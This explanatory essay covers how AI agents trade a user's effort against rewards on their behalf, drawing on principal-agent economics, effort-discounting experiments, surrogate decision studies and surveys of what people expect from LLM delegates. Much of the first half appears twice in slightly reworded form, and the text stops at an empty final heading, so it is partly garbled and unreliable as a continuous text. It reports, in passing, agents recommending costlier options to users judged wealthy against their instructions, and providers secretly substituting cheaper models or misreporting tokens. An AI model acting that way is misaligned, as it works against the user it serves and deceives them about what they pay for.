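# How AI agents trade off effort against reward when they choose for someone else

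## What it means to weigh effort against reward for another person

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary language, with instructions and tools such as a web browser or a calendar. People use them to shop, book travel and manage appointments, and many of these tasks involve a trade-off between effort and reward. For example, a cheaper flight may leave at five in the morning, a refund may take an hour on hold, and a better-paid shift may run until midnight. When an agent makes such a choice for someone, that person makes the effort it requires.

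Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the party that takes it on the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply these terms to AI systems and point out that delegation is only useful if the agent can use some judgement of its own. An assistant that had to ask before every step would save little effort. But the same freedom causes harm when the agent's goals differ from the principal's.

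In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) gave six language models a case of this kind. A user has just arrived at an appointment they have already paid for and has nothing else to do that day. A notification offers a partial refund if the user waits longer, in a room with snacks and a bathroom. The model, acting as the user's assistant, must answer yes or no.

Suppose the offer is €4 for an hour's wait. Whether the assistant should accept depends on the user's price of effort, the smallest reward for which that person would wait. Accepting leaves a user whose price is €3 better off by €1, but a user whose price is €12 worse off by €8. Based on the thresholds Cedro and colleagues measured, three of the six models they tested (all since superseded) would have accepted the €4 and three would have declined it, so three would have chosen wrongly for any given user.

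In this example, wrongly accepting loses more than wrongly declining. If the assistant thinks it is equally likely to be serving either user, accepting loses €3.50 on average, while declining loses nothing compared with going in on time. Accepting makes sense only if the chance of serving the €3 user exceeds eight in nine. Asking the user would be worth 50 cents on average, minus the bother of the question.

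Economists often value time by what it could have earned, so they commonly measure it by the wage rate, as He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*. But lost earnings can't fully explain why one person's hour would be worth four times another's here, since the user has no other commitments. The value also depends on boredom, tiredness and dislike of waiting rooms, which an agent can't look up in a table of wages.

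### Value of the reward, cost of the effort

The usual way to write the trade down is to subtract the cost of the effort from the value of the reward:

U = u(reward) − v(effort)

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, use this form for a worker who chooses how much to work. The reward is consumption after tax, and the effort is labour. They assume that u rises more slowly as consumption grows, so each extra euro adds a little less than the one before. They also assume that v rises faster as labour grows, so each extra hour is a greater burden than the last.

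Both assumptions matter to an agent. Because u flattens, €4 means less to a rich user than to a poor one, and the rich user's price of effort in euros will be higher even if both dislike waiting equally. Because v steepens, a person has no single hourly price. If the cost of waiting grows with the square of the time, a user who wants €3 for one hour wants €12 for two, which puts the second hour at €9. The assistant that rightly took €4 for the first hour should refuse €4 for the next. (Psychologists study the same trade under the name effort discounting: a reward loses value to a person as the effort needed to get it rises.)

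### Two kinds of effort, and who pays for them

In the classic economic theory of principals and agents, the agent makes the effort. An employer can't see how hard an employee works, so the employer designs the pay to make working hard worthwhile. In the waiting-room case, the principal makes the effort and always bears the time, fatigue or discomfort, because no contract can transfer the hour of waiting to the software.

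The agent's own effort is the computing, time and tool calls it uses on a task. Who pays for these depends on the contract. Providers commonly bill for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model reads and writes, including those it produces while reasoning before it answers, so extra reasoning adds to the user's bill. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) count the user's wait for the answer as a further burden. They add that the user can't tell, even from a good result, whether the extra reasoning was necessary.

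Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyze a different arrangement, in which the agent is a business that buys its own computing and receives a share of the value of what it produces. For a given model, the agent stops adding tokens once its share of the value they would add no longer covers their cost. It therefore stops sooner than would be best for the two parties together.

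Billing by the token doesn't solve this. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* describes how it encourages long-winded answers and needless reasoning. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) describes the opposite incentive, since a firm paid a fixed price per token earns more by secretly running a cheaper, worse model. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) observes that a provider could also misreport the number of tokens, because the user never sees how they were generated. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side takes actions that the other pays for and can't observe.

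The two kinds of effort can also substitute for each other. An agent that stops searching early saves computing but may leave its user with the longer wait. If an agent runs up €1.50 in charges while deciding about the €4 offer, those charges exceed the €1 the first user stood to gain.

### The delegated choice rule

Zhang and colleagues give a compact rule for what an agent does when it chooses for someone. With their symbols put into words, the agent scores every option as

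score = estimated utility to the principal + any added objective

and picks the option with the highest score. The estimated utility has two ingredients, a picture of what the principal values and a picture of how much effort each option will take. The added objective covers everything else that tilts the choice, such as a platform's interest in completed bookings.

Delegation is faithful, in their terms, when both pictures are accurate and the added objective is zero. The agent then maximises the principal's utility, as the principal would. If both face the same options, the agent can't do better than this, and any other choice leaves the principal equally well off or worse off. Delegating can still be worthwhile, because this comparison assumes a principal who has seen every option and chosen perfectly, without effort. An agent helps by finding options that the principal would have missed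 and by sparing them the work of deciding.

The rule describes behaviour and doesn't require the agent to want anything. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which examines the advice of personal agents, also makes no assumption about intentions and treats the agent as a function from context and prices to recommendations.

### Four ways to get it wrong

The agent can misjudge the principal's preferences, even without a bad motive. For example, it values the hour at €3 when the user would have wanted €12, which leaves the user €8 worse off. The fault may not lie with the agent alone. Korinek and Balwit distinguish working out what the principal wants from conveying it to the system, and mistakes can occur at either step. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) makes a similar point that problems can start when people who write instructions for an AI agent cannot fully articulate what they prefer.

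An agent can also misjudge the effort. Suppose it knows that its user wants €3 for every hour of waiting, and it accepts €4 for a one-hour wait at a clinic where such waits usually take three hours. If this one does too, the user gives up €9 worth of time for €4. In Zhang and colleagues' model, such a mistake changes how the agent ranks the options but not how much work each one takes, so the principal (here, the user) has to do the extra work. This error gets less attention than mistakes about the user's preferences, perhaps because experiments usually state the effort in the prompt. Outside experiments, the agent has to estimate it.

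An added objective works differently. Suppose the booking platform is short of slots and instructs the agent to favour delays, with a weight equivalent to €2. A user whose price is €5 should decline the €4, since accepting would leave that user €1 worse off. With the added weight, accepting scores plus €1, so the agent accepts. For the €12 user, accepting still scores minus €6, so the agent declines. If the agent's estimates are right and it finds the highest-scoring option, the principal's loss can't exceed the extra weight that the added objective gives that option over the one that is best for the principal. A small weight therefore changes only close decisions, though an agent that makes thousands of them will change many. Pressure from a platform could also reduce effort, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, a model might interpret heavy pressure as a sign of overwork and cut the user's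 hours.

Finally, the agent can have the right objective and still fail to find the best option. An offer further down the clinic's page pays €4 for a wait of only 20 minutes. For the user who wants €3 an hour, that offer is worth €3 after subtracting the value of the time, while the hour's wait is worth €1. An agent that took the first acceptable offer has therefore left its user €2 worse off. Sometimes the agent sees every option but gets the arithmetic wrong. In a working-hours experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models followed the stated criterion closely when they could read off each option's score, and much less closely when they had to apply a formula.

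A single choice rarely shows which of these has happened. If the agent accepts €4 on behalf of the user whose price is €12, it may have underestimated that price, or it may have estimated it correctly but valued a platform's interest at more than €8. Errors can also cancel out. If an hour of waiting costs the user €6, an agent that values the hour at €3 but expects a one-hour wait to last two hours will still arrive at the correct cost of €6.

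Some cases cannot be clearly classified. *Et Tu, Brute?* uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent recommending more expensive options to users it thinks are wealthy, unprompted and even when the user has told it not to. The model may have picked up an added objective in training, or it may be making a crude guess that rich people care less about money. That guess would have some basis because u flattens, but the agent should not act on it when the user has explicitly ruled it out.

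### Choosing "as the principal would"

All of this assumes that the principal has a utility function for the agent to estimate, but leaves open what should define it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that an AI system could align with, from literal instructions to moral values. For everyday trade-offs between effort and reward, the three most relevant standards are what the principal would choose, what they say they want, and what would serve them best.

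A person's instructions, habits and interests can each favor a different choice. Suppose a user called Marta is at the clinic and is offered €4 to wait an hour, or €20 to come back tomorrow, which would mean an extra hour of travel. She has told her assistant not to move her appointments, so by her instruction she should go in now. Whenever she has had such offers before, she has taken the small immediate refund over the larger, later one, so her habits favor waiting the hour. But she is behind on her rent and free tomorrow, and if she went through her bank statement she would value an hour of her time at about €6, so coming back tomorrow is in her interests.

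At the €6 valuation, going in now gains her nothing, waiting loses her €2 and coming back gains her €14. An agent that copied her habits would match her behaviour perfectly but leave her €16 short of the best option, while an obedient one would leave her €14 short. Whether either agent made a mistake depends on the standard that she, or whoever is grading the agent, applies.

Past behaviour is an attractive guide to preferences because there is data on it. But Gabriel stresses that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Marta's record fits impatience and hatred of the bus equally well. Gabriel also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little learn to expect little. This seems to me a serious worry for decisions about effort, since an agent trained on the choices of someone used to bad pay would keep accepting low pay for that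 person's time.

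## What it means to weigh effort against reward for another person

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision. Most current agents combine a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary language, with instructions and tools such as a web browser or a calendar. People use them to shop, book travel and manage appointments, and many of these tasks involve a trade-off between effort and reward. For example, the cheaper flight may leave at five in the morning, a refund may take an hour on hold, or the better-paid shift may run until midnight. When an agent makes such a choice, the person it works for has to get up early or wait on hold.

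Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the party that takes it on the agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply these terms to AI systems and point out that delegation is only worthwhile if the agent has some freedom to use its own judgement. An assistant that had to ask before every step would save the principal little work. But the same freedom causes harm when the agent's goals differ from the principal's.

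Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, put a case of this kind to six language models. A user has just arrived at an appointment, already paid for it and has nothing else to do that day. A notification offers a partial refund for waiting longer, in a room with snacks and a bathroom. The model, acting as the user's assistant, must answer yes or no.

Suppose the offer is €4 for an hour's wait. Whether the assistant should accept depends on the user's price of effort, the smallest reward for which they would accept the wait. Accepting leaves a user whose price is €3 better off by €1, and a user whose price is €12 worse off by €8. Based on the thresholds that Cedro and colleagues measured, three of their six models (all since superseded) would have accepted the €4 and three would have declined it, so three would have chosen wrongly whoever the user was.

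In this example, the possible loss from accepting is much larger than the possible gain. If the assistant considers the two users equally likely, accepting loses €3.50 on average, while declining leaves the user no worse off than going in on time. Accepting makes sense only if the chance of serving the €3 user exceeds eight in nine. Asking the user would be worth 50 cents on average, less whatever bother the question causes.

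Economists often value time by what it could have earned, so they commonly measure it by the wage rate (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*). Wages can't fully explain why one person's hour would be worth four times another's here, since the user has no other commitments. The value also depends on boredom, tiredness and dislike of waiting rooms, which an agent can't look up in a table of wages.

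### Value of the reward, cost of the effort

The usual way to write the trade down is to subtract the cost of the effort from the value of the reward:

U = u(reward) − v(effort)

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, use this form for a worker who chooses how much to work, where the reward is consumption after tax and the effort is labour. They assume that u rises at a decreasing rate, so each extra euro adds a little less than the one before, and that v rises at an increasing rate, so each extra hour is a greater burden than the last.

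Both assumptions matter to an agent. Because u flattens, €4 means less to a rich user than to a poor one, and the rich user's price of effort in euros will be higher even if both dislike waiting equally. Because v steepens, a person has no single hourly price. If the cost of waiting grows with the square of the time, a user who wants €3 for one hour wants €12 for two, which puts the second hour at €9. The assistant that rightly took €4 for the first hour should refuse €4 for the next. (Psychologists study the same trade under the name effort discounting: a reward loses value to a person as the effort needed to get it rises.)

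### Two kinds of effort, and who pays for them

The classic economic theory of principals and agents deals with the agent's effort. An employer can't see how hard an employee works, so the employer designs the pay to make working hard worthwhile. In the waiting-room case, the effort is the principal's own time, fatigue or discomfort, and no contract can shift it to the software.

The agent also expends effort of its own, in the computing, time and tool calls it uses on a task. Who pays for that depends on the contract. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers commonly bill for them, including those a model produces while reasoning before it answers. Extra reasoning therefore adds to the user's bill, and Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, count the user's wait for the answer as a further drawback. They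 add that even when the result is good, the user can't tell from it whether the extra reasoning was necessary.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyze a different arrangement, in which the agent is a business that buys its own computing and receives a share of the value of its output. For a given model, the agent stops adding tokens once its share of the next improvement no longer covers their cost, which is sooner than would be best for the two parties together.

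Billing by the token doesn't solve this. Sreenivas and Larson describe the incentive to produce long-winded answers and needless reasoning, and *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) points out that a firm charging a fixed price per token earns more by secretly running a cheaper, worse model. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) observes that a provider could even misreport the number of tokens, because the user never sees how they were generated. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side takes actions that the other pays for and can't observe.

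The two kinds of effort can also substitute for each other. An agent that stops searching early uses less computing but may leave its user with the longer wait. If an agent runs up €1.50 in charges while deciding about the €4 offer, the decision costs more than the €1 that the €3 user stood to gain.

### The delegated choice rule

Zhang and colleagues give a compact rule for what an agent does when it chooses for someone. In words, the agent scores every option as

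score = estimated utility to the principal + any added objective

and picks the option with the highest score. The estimated utility has two ingredients, a picture of what the principal values and a picture of how much effort each option will take. The added objective covers everything else that tilts the choice, such as a platform's interest in completed bookings.

Delegation is faithful, in their terms, when both pictures are accurate and the added objective is zero. The agent then picks the option that maximises the principal's utility, as the principal would have done. If both face the same options, the agent can at best match the principal's own best choice, and any other choice leaves the principal no better off and usually worse off. This comparison assumes a principal who sees every option and chooses perfectly without effort. An agent helps by finding options the principal would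 have missed and by sparing them the work of deciding.

The rule describes behaviour and doesn't require the agent to want anything. Similarly, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, treats the agent as a function from context and prices to recommendations and assumes nothing about its intentions.

### Four ways to get it wrong

The agent can misjudge the principal's preferences without any bad motive. It values the hour at €3 when the user would have wanted €12, which leaves the user €8 worse off. The fault may not lie with the agent alone. Korinek and Balwit separate working out what the principal wants from conveying it to the system, and mistakes can occur at either step. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) similarly notes that the problem can start with people who write instructions for an AI agent but cannot fully articulate what they prefer.

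The agent can also misjudge the effort. Suppose it correctly values its user's time at a constant €3 an hour and accepts an offer of €4 for a one-hour wait at a clinic where a promised hour usually turns into three. If the wait takes three hours, the user has given up €9 worth of time for €4. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, such a mistake changes how the agent ranks the options but not how much work each one takes, so the principal has to do the extra work. This failure is easy to overlook because the prompt states the effort in experiments like the waiting-room one, while elsewhere the agent has to estimate it.

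An added objective works differently. If the booking platform is short of slots, it might instruct the agent to favour delays by giving them a bonus equivalent to €2. A user whose price is €5 should decline the €4, since accepting costs that user €1 on balance. With the bonus, accepting scores plus €1, so the agent accepts. For the €12 user, accepting still scores minus €6, so the agent declines as before. If the agent's estimates are right and it finds the highest score, the principal's loss can't exceed the extra weight that the added objective gives to the chosen option over the one that is best for the principal. A small bonus therefore changes only close decisions, though an agent that makes thousands of close decisions will change a lot of them. An added objective can also push towards less effort. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might treat heavy pressure from a platform as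 a sign of overwork and cut the user's hours.

Finally, the agent can have the right objective and still fail to find the best option. The clinic's page also lists, further down, an offer of €4 for a 20-minute wait. The user who wants €3 an hour would come out €3 ahead with that offer but only €1 ahead with the hour's wait, so an agent that took the first acceptable offer has cost its user €2. An agent can also see every option and get the arithmetic wrong. In a working-hours experiment by Zhang and colleagues, models followed the stated criterion closely when they could read off each option's score, but much less closely when they had to apply a formula.

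A single choice rarely shows which of these has happened. If the agent accepts €4 for the user whose price is €12, it may have underestimated that price, or estimated it correctly and valued a platform's interest at more than €8. Errors can also cancel. If an hour of waiting costs the user €6, an agent that values the hour at €3 but expects a one-hour wait to last two hours still arrives at the correct cost of €6.

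Some cases can't be clearly classified. *Et Tu, Brute?* uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent recommending more expensive options to users it thinks are wealthy, without being asked and even when the user has told it not to. The model may have picked up an added objective in training, or it may be making a crude guess that rich people care less about money. That guess would have some basis, given the flattening of u, but the agent should not act on it when the user has explicitly ruled it out.

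### Choosing "as the principal would"

All of this assumes that the principal has a utility function for the agent to estimate, so we need to decide what that function should be based on. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with, from literal instructions to moral values. For everyday trades of effort against reward, three standards matter most: what the principal would choose, what the principal says they want, and what would serve the principal best.

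A user's instructions, habits and interests can each favor a different choice. Suppose Marta is at the clinic and can go in now, get €4 back for waiting an hour, or get €20 back for coming back tomorrow, which means an extra hour of travel. She has told her assistant not to move her appointments. Her record shows that she has always taken the small, immediate refund over the larger, later one. She is also behind on her rent and free tomorrow, and if she looked at her bank statement, she would value an hour of her time at about €6. Following her instruction would mean going in now, following her habits would mean waiting the hour, and serving her interests would mean coming back tomorrow.

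At the €6 valuation, going in now gains her nothing, waiting loses her €2 and coming back gains her €14. An agent that copied her habits would match her behaviour perfectly but leave her €16 short of the best option. An agent that obeyed her would leave her €14 short. Whether either agent made a mistake depends on which standard she, or whoever is grading the agent, uses.

Past behaviour is a useful guide because there is data on it. But as Gabriel stresses, many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Impatience and a hatred of the bus would explain Marta's record equally well. Gabriel also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little learn to expect little. This is a serious worry for decisions about effort, because an agent that learned from the choices of someone used to bad pay would keep accepting low pay for that person's time.

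An agent that follows its principal's words can do better than its user does. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe this as "do as I say, not as I do". They also warn that people can be poor judges of their own preferences, especially when the questions are hypothetical or artificial. Words also need interpreting. Marta probably wasn't thinking of a €20 refund when she gave her instruction, and Gabriel distinguishes instructions from intentions for cases like hers.

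The standard of serving the principal best avoids these errors but is the hardest to apply. Clatterbuck and colleagues set it aside because, where someone's deep preferences differ from both their words and their behaviour, developers would have to impose norms that no user supplied. Gabriel counts autonomy among the goods that make up well-being, so an agent that ignores Marta's instruction for her own good also takes away some of the well-being it is supposed to provide. That is hard to justify for €14, particularly when telling her about the offer would take a few seconds of her time.

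How an agent should weigh effort against reward depends largely on what sort of agent it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxies, which should reproduce their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes the developer sets to get a good result. The distinction also applies to effort. Someone who installs a program sold as taking every available refund has chosen to put a low value on their own time. A general assistant that looks after someone's calendar is closer to a proxy, and it should turn down the €4 if its user would want €12.

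## What people choose for themselves and for each other

An assistant can only turn down €4 on behalf of a user who wants €12 if it has some way of finding out that the user wants €12. Psychologists and economists mostly infer such prices from choices. They offer someone more money for more effort, vary the amounts, and look for the point at which the person changes their mind. (Researchers can put the same choices to an AI agent, which makes these methods useful for testing agents too.)

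### Measuring a person's price of effort

*Worth the ‘EEfRT’?* (Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues, 2009) introduced the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, in which effort means pressing a button. On each trial, the participant chooses an easy or a hard version. The easy one takes 30 presses with the index finger in 7 seconds and pays $1.00. The hard one takes 100 presses with the little finger of the weaker hand in 21 seconds and pays between $1.24 and $4.30. Participants who finish have a 12%, 50% or 88% chance of winning the money, and the screen shows them which beforehand.

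The 61 participants chose the hard version more often as the reward and the chance of winning it went up. People who scored higher on a scale of anhedonia, a reduced interest in pleasant things, chose it less often. This difference was clearest when the reward was above $3.50 and the chance of winning was 50%. Everyone completed at least 96% of their trials, so an inability to press fast enough doesn't explain why some people chose the hard version less often. However, a hard trial lasted about 30 seconds and an easy one about 15, and the session stopped after 20 minutes, so someone who picked the easy version may have been saving time for better trials later. The task is therefore good for ranking people by their willingness to work, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much money they would need to make 70 extra presses worthwhile.

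*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured how much money people would give up to avoid mental effort. Participants did the n-back task, in which they watched letters appear one at a time and said whether each matched the letter shown n places earlier. The task gets harder as n rises. After practising every level, they chose between $2 for repeating a hard level and a smaller sum for repeating the easiest. Suppose someone prefers $2 for the 4-back to $1 for the 1-back. The offer for the 1-back then rises to $1.50. If they now take it, it drops to $1.25, and after six choices it is close to the amount that would make the two offers equally attractive to them. The experimenters then picked one of the choices at random and had the participant repeat the chosen task for the money offered.

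On average, the 25 younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back at $0.98, and the 25 older adults valued it at $0.40. The added difficulty therefore reduced its value by $1.02 for the younger group and $1.60 for the older group. Participants were paid for keeping up their effort, regardless of accuracy. The value still fell with difficulty after the researchers controlled for accuracy and response times, so people weren't avoiding the harder task only because they did it badly.

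These prices are for doing the 4-back instead of the 1-back, and the 1-back also takes effort. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (2026) replaced the easy task with no task, to see whether people would make any mental effort. An assistant usually needs a price measured against doing no task, because its user can say no.

Westbrook and colleagues also asked participants to rate how demanding each level felt. They then used the ratings and the choices together to predict questionnaire scores for how much people enjoy hard thinking in daily life. Only the choices helped with the prediction. I would have expected the ratings to predict the scores better, since both are self-reports. The relationship was weak, though, and the choices alone explained only about 10% of the differences between people's scores.

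Economists also run real-effort experiments, which give people dull work and let them decide how much to do for a given rate of pay, or when to do it. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had participants count the zeros in strings of digits and divide 360 of these tasks between two Wednesdays a week apart, at various exchange rates. They made the decision on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, just before the work began. Reddinger measured their impatience by β, the weight a person gives to later discomfort relative to today's. β was about 0.90 when each decision had only a one-in-ten chance of counting, and 0.28 when the decision was certain to count.

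To see how large that difference is, suppose the burden of work grows with the square of the number of tasks, and each task put off adds one to the later week. On Monday, a participant would plan 180 tasks for each week. On Wednesday, someone with a β of 0.90 would want to do about 170 that day, and someone with a β of 0.28 only about 79. An assistant that books work for its user therefore has to decide whether to follow Monday's preferences or Wednesday's. It should also be wary of answers to questions with nothing at stake, which may hide most of the temptation to put work off.

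### How value falls as effort rises

Researchers measure how much reward offsets the effort at only a few levels of effort, so they fit a curve to estimate the rest. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* gives the three simplest forms of this curve in the same notation. V is the value of the offer to the person, R is the reward, E is the effort, and k is a number that is higher for people who mind effort more.

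- Linear: V = R − kE
- Parabolic: V = R − kE²
- Hyperbolic: V = R / (1 + kE)

Suppose the reward is €10 and the effort scale runs up to 1. We can compare the curves by choosing k for each so that the €10 is worth €8 at an effort of 0.4, and then doubling the effort to 0.8.

| Curve | k | Value of €10 at effort 0.4 | Value of €10 at effort 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | €8.00 | €6.00 |
| Parabolic | 12.5 | €8.00 | €2.00 |
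| Hyperbolic | 0.625 | €8.00 | €6.67 |

An agent that had seen its user choose only among easy tasks couldn't tell these curves apart, and at the higher effort it could be wrong by more than €4.

The curves also differ in how they treat larger rewards and refusals. If the reward rises to €20 at an effort of 0.4, the linear and parabolic curves still subtract €2, while the hyperbolic curve subtracts €4. At full effort, the parabolic value of the €10 is minus €2.50, so the person would rather do nothing. The hyperbolic value never reaches zero, so taken literally, it describes someone who would accept any amount of effort for a cent if the alternative were nothing. This makes it a poor guide for an assistant whose main decision is whether to decline.

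For physical effort, most of the evidence favours the parabola or something close to it. Chong, Apps and colleagues (2017), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs*, had 34 people choose between offers that involved squeezing a handle at up to a third of their maximum strength, and a parabola fitted their choices best. *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* (2015) found that light effort hardly lowers a reward's value and that the loss grows once the work feels tiring. In *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* (2021), subtracting a penalty for effort from the reward described 17 of 20 people better than hyperbolic discounting did.

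The shape of the curve for mental effort is less settled. Chong and colleagues also had the same 34 people make choices about a task that required switching attention between streams of letters, and found that a hyperbola fitted best. In Westbrook and colleagues' letter-matching task, value fell in a roughly straight line. Białaszek, Marcowski and Ostaszewski (2017), in *Physical and cognitive effort discounting across different reward magnitudes*, tested seven curves on 114 people, with hand squeezes as the physical effort and sums as the mental effort. They found that V = R − kEˢ fitted best overall for both. This is the linear curve when s is 1 and the parabola when s is 2.

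Białaszek and colleagues conclude that each added unit of effort lowers a reward's value by more than the one before, but their estimates make me doubt that this holds for most individuals. When they fitted the curve to the group's median choices, s, the parameter that sets the curve's shape, was above 1 throughout, which supports their conclusion. When they fitted each person separately, the median s was between 0.74 and 0.85 for the two smaller rewards, which means that the first units of effort lowered the value most. The payments and the work were also hypothetical. For mental effort, then, an agent would do better to collect a user's choices at several levels of difficulty than to assume the curve's shape.

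### How much people differ

The differences between people are at least as large as the differences between curves. In one offer, Białaszek and colleagues proposed 80 złoty (about $28 by their exchange rate) for adding up 150 sets of three four-digit numbers. Their estimates for individuals, using an exponential curve, imply that the median participant valued this offer as much as about 38 złoty for no effort, while a quarter valued it at 61 złoty or more and another quarter at 12 or less.

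If an agent knows only the median price and can either accept the sums for 80 złoty or take 50 złoty for doing nothing, it takes the 50. That suits people who hate sums but costs the quarter of people keenest to do them at least 11 złoty each, and no single assumed price could serve both groups.

Even for the same person, how much effort lowers the value of a reward also depends on the size of the reward. By the same estimates, at the median discount rate, the 150 sums lowered the value of the 80 złoty reward by about 42 złoty and that of a 3,000 złoty reward by about 630 złoty. The second reduction is a much larger sum but a smaller share of the reward, so neither a fixed amount nor a fixed percentage would describe these choices well.

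The obvious clues an agent might already have about a user are weak guides to how much reward that user would want for an effort. Westbrook and colleagues found a large effect of age, but *Aging and Economic Preferences* (2023), which pools the studies on the subject, found no significant effect on effort preferences overall, though a small number of studies showed signs of one for mental effort. Willingness to make one kind of effort is also a poor guide to willingness to make the other. Chong and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.22) between people's physical and mental discount rates, which with 34 participants could easily be chance.

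A user's own earlier choices look like a more promising guide to how much effort they would accept for a reward. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, asked 23 students on three occasions to choose between small rewards for a minute's walk and larger ones for walks of 10 to 120 minutes. Most of the variation was between people rather than between sessions, particularly for effort. The rewards were hypothetical. The longer walks also took more time, so the results mix effort with time, as would an assistant's decision about whether its user should walk across town.

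### Effort that people want

In all three curves, effort only reduces value. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argue in *The Effort Paradox* that although people avoid effort, they also value some things because of it. For example, mountaineers climb even though they could see the view from a helicopter, and people grow fond of furniture they have put together themselves.

The standard method can't detect a preference for harder tasks, because it assumes that everyone likes the easiest task best. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* (2023) reports an experiment with the letter-matching task that dropped this assumption. Most participants still valued the harder levels less, but a minority clearly preferred the 2-, 3- or 4-back to the 1-back. They may have enjoyed the challenge, or they may have been avoiding the boredom of the 1-back.

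In practice, an agent may struggle to tell the effort a person wants to avoid from the effort they value. Nobody is likely to value an hour in a waiting room, but an assistant that books the cable car for someone who wanted to climb the mountain saves them four hours of effort and spoils their day. In the basic equation, v(effort) can be negative over some range, and the agent has to learn from the user where that range lies.

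### Choosing for someone else and working for someone else

Experiments on effort or decisions "for others" are of two kinds. In the first, a person makes a choice and somebody else lives with the result. In the second, a person does the work and somebody else gets the reward. An AI agent that accepts a wait on its user's behalf is choosing for someone else, as in the first kind, because the user does the waiting.

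The best-known evidence on choosing for others comes from medicine, where relatives often decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

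People who know each other well still get about one answer in three wrong, on questions that matter far more than a refund. I wouldn't assume the same error rate for choices about effort, though. Predicting whether your husband would want a ventilator is very different from predicting whether he would wait an hour for €4, which you may have watched him do. A percentage of correct answers also doesn't show how serious each mistake is.

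People's choices for others can also lean in one direction. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision Making for Others Involving Risk*, combined the experiments on risky choices and found that people take slightly more risk for others than for themselves. People might also accept more effort for others, such as a long walk, because they don't have to make it themselves, but the results on risk don't establish that.

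Experiments on working for others find the opposite temptation, to put in less effort. In *Prosocial Apathy for Helping Others When Effort Is Required* (Lockwood and colleagues, 2017), people squeezed a handle to earn money either for themselves or for a stranger. They were less willing to choose the hard squeezes for the stranger, and used less force when they did choose them. *Effort and time costs influence motivational asymmetries in self-benefitting vs pro-environmental decisions* (2025) found that people showed a similar gap, on average, between working for themselves and for the environment, although some showed little or no difference.

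In these last results, participants held back because they bore the effort themselves. When an AI agent accepts a wait for its user, the user bears the delay, so these results don't predict how agents will behave. They are more comparable to cases where an agent puts its own effort into a search that benefits the user.

### What people expect of a language model that acts for them

People may want an agent to match its principal's preferences, but they may also think that some choices are improper for a machine to make, or for a person to make through a machine. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested this with two standard economic games, neither of which involves effort.

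Their first experiment used the Dictator Game, in which one player divides £10 with another, who has no say. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated all eleven whole-pound splits on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half rated decisions made by a human, and half rated decisions made by a language model to which a human had delegated the task. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people believe others approve of as well as their own opinions.

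Participants in both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. But they rated eight of the eleven splits as less appropriate when a language model made them, including every split that favoured its principal. Niszczota and Antoniou read this as an aversion to machines being ungenerous. I think that explains only part of the result, because the rating of the equal split fell by 0.20, about as much as that of any selfish split. An equal split isn't ungenerous, so participants seem to object partly to handing over the decision at all.

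The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In it, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. They were about as comfortable with a language model rejecting offers for its principal as with a person doing so. When a language model made the offer instead of a person, they found it no more acceptable to reject a low offer, but more acceptable to reject one that gave away more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that this is because such a generous offer is unfair to the person the model works for. Participants might also have taken it for a malfunction. In earlier experiments on actual behaviour, which the two researchers discuss, people were instead less likely to reject generous offers from an AI.

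If their interpretation is right, people expect an agent to look after its principal without exploiting third parties. By that standard, an assistant could reject a poor refund offer outright, but it should not give away its user's time to be agreeable. It is unclear how far this applies to effort, because both games divide money that nobody worked for, and Niszczota and Antoniou note that people feel less obliged to share money they had to work for. A user who has already spent an hour in the waiting room may feel entitled to a bigger share of the refund and may expect their assistant to bargain for it.

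## The price an agent puts on a user's waiting, walking, hunger and pain

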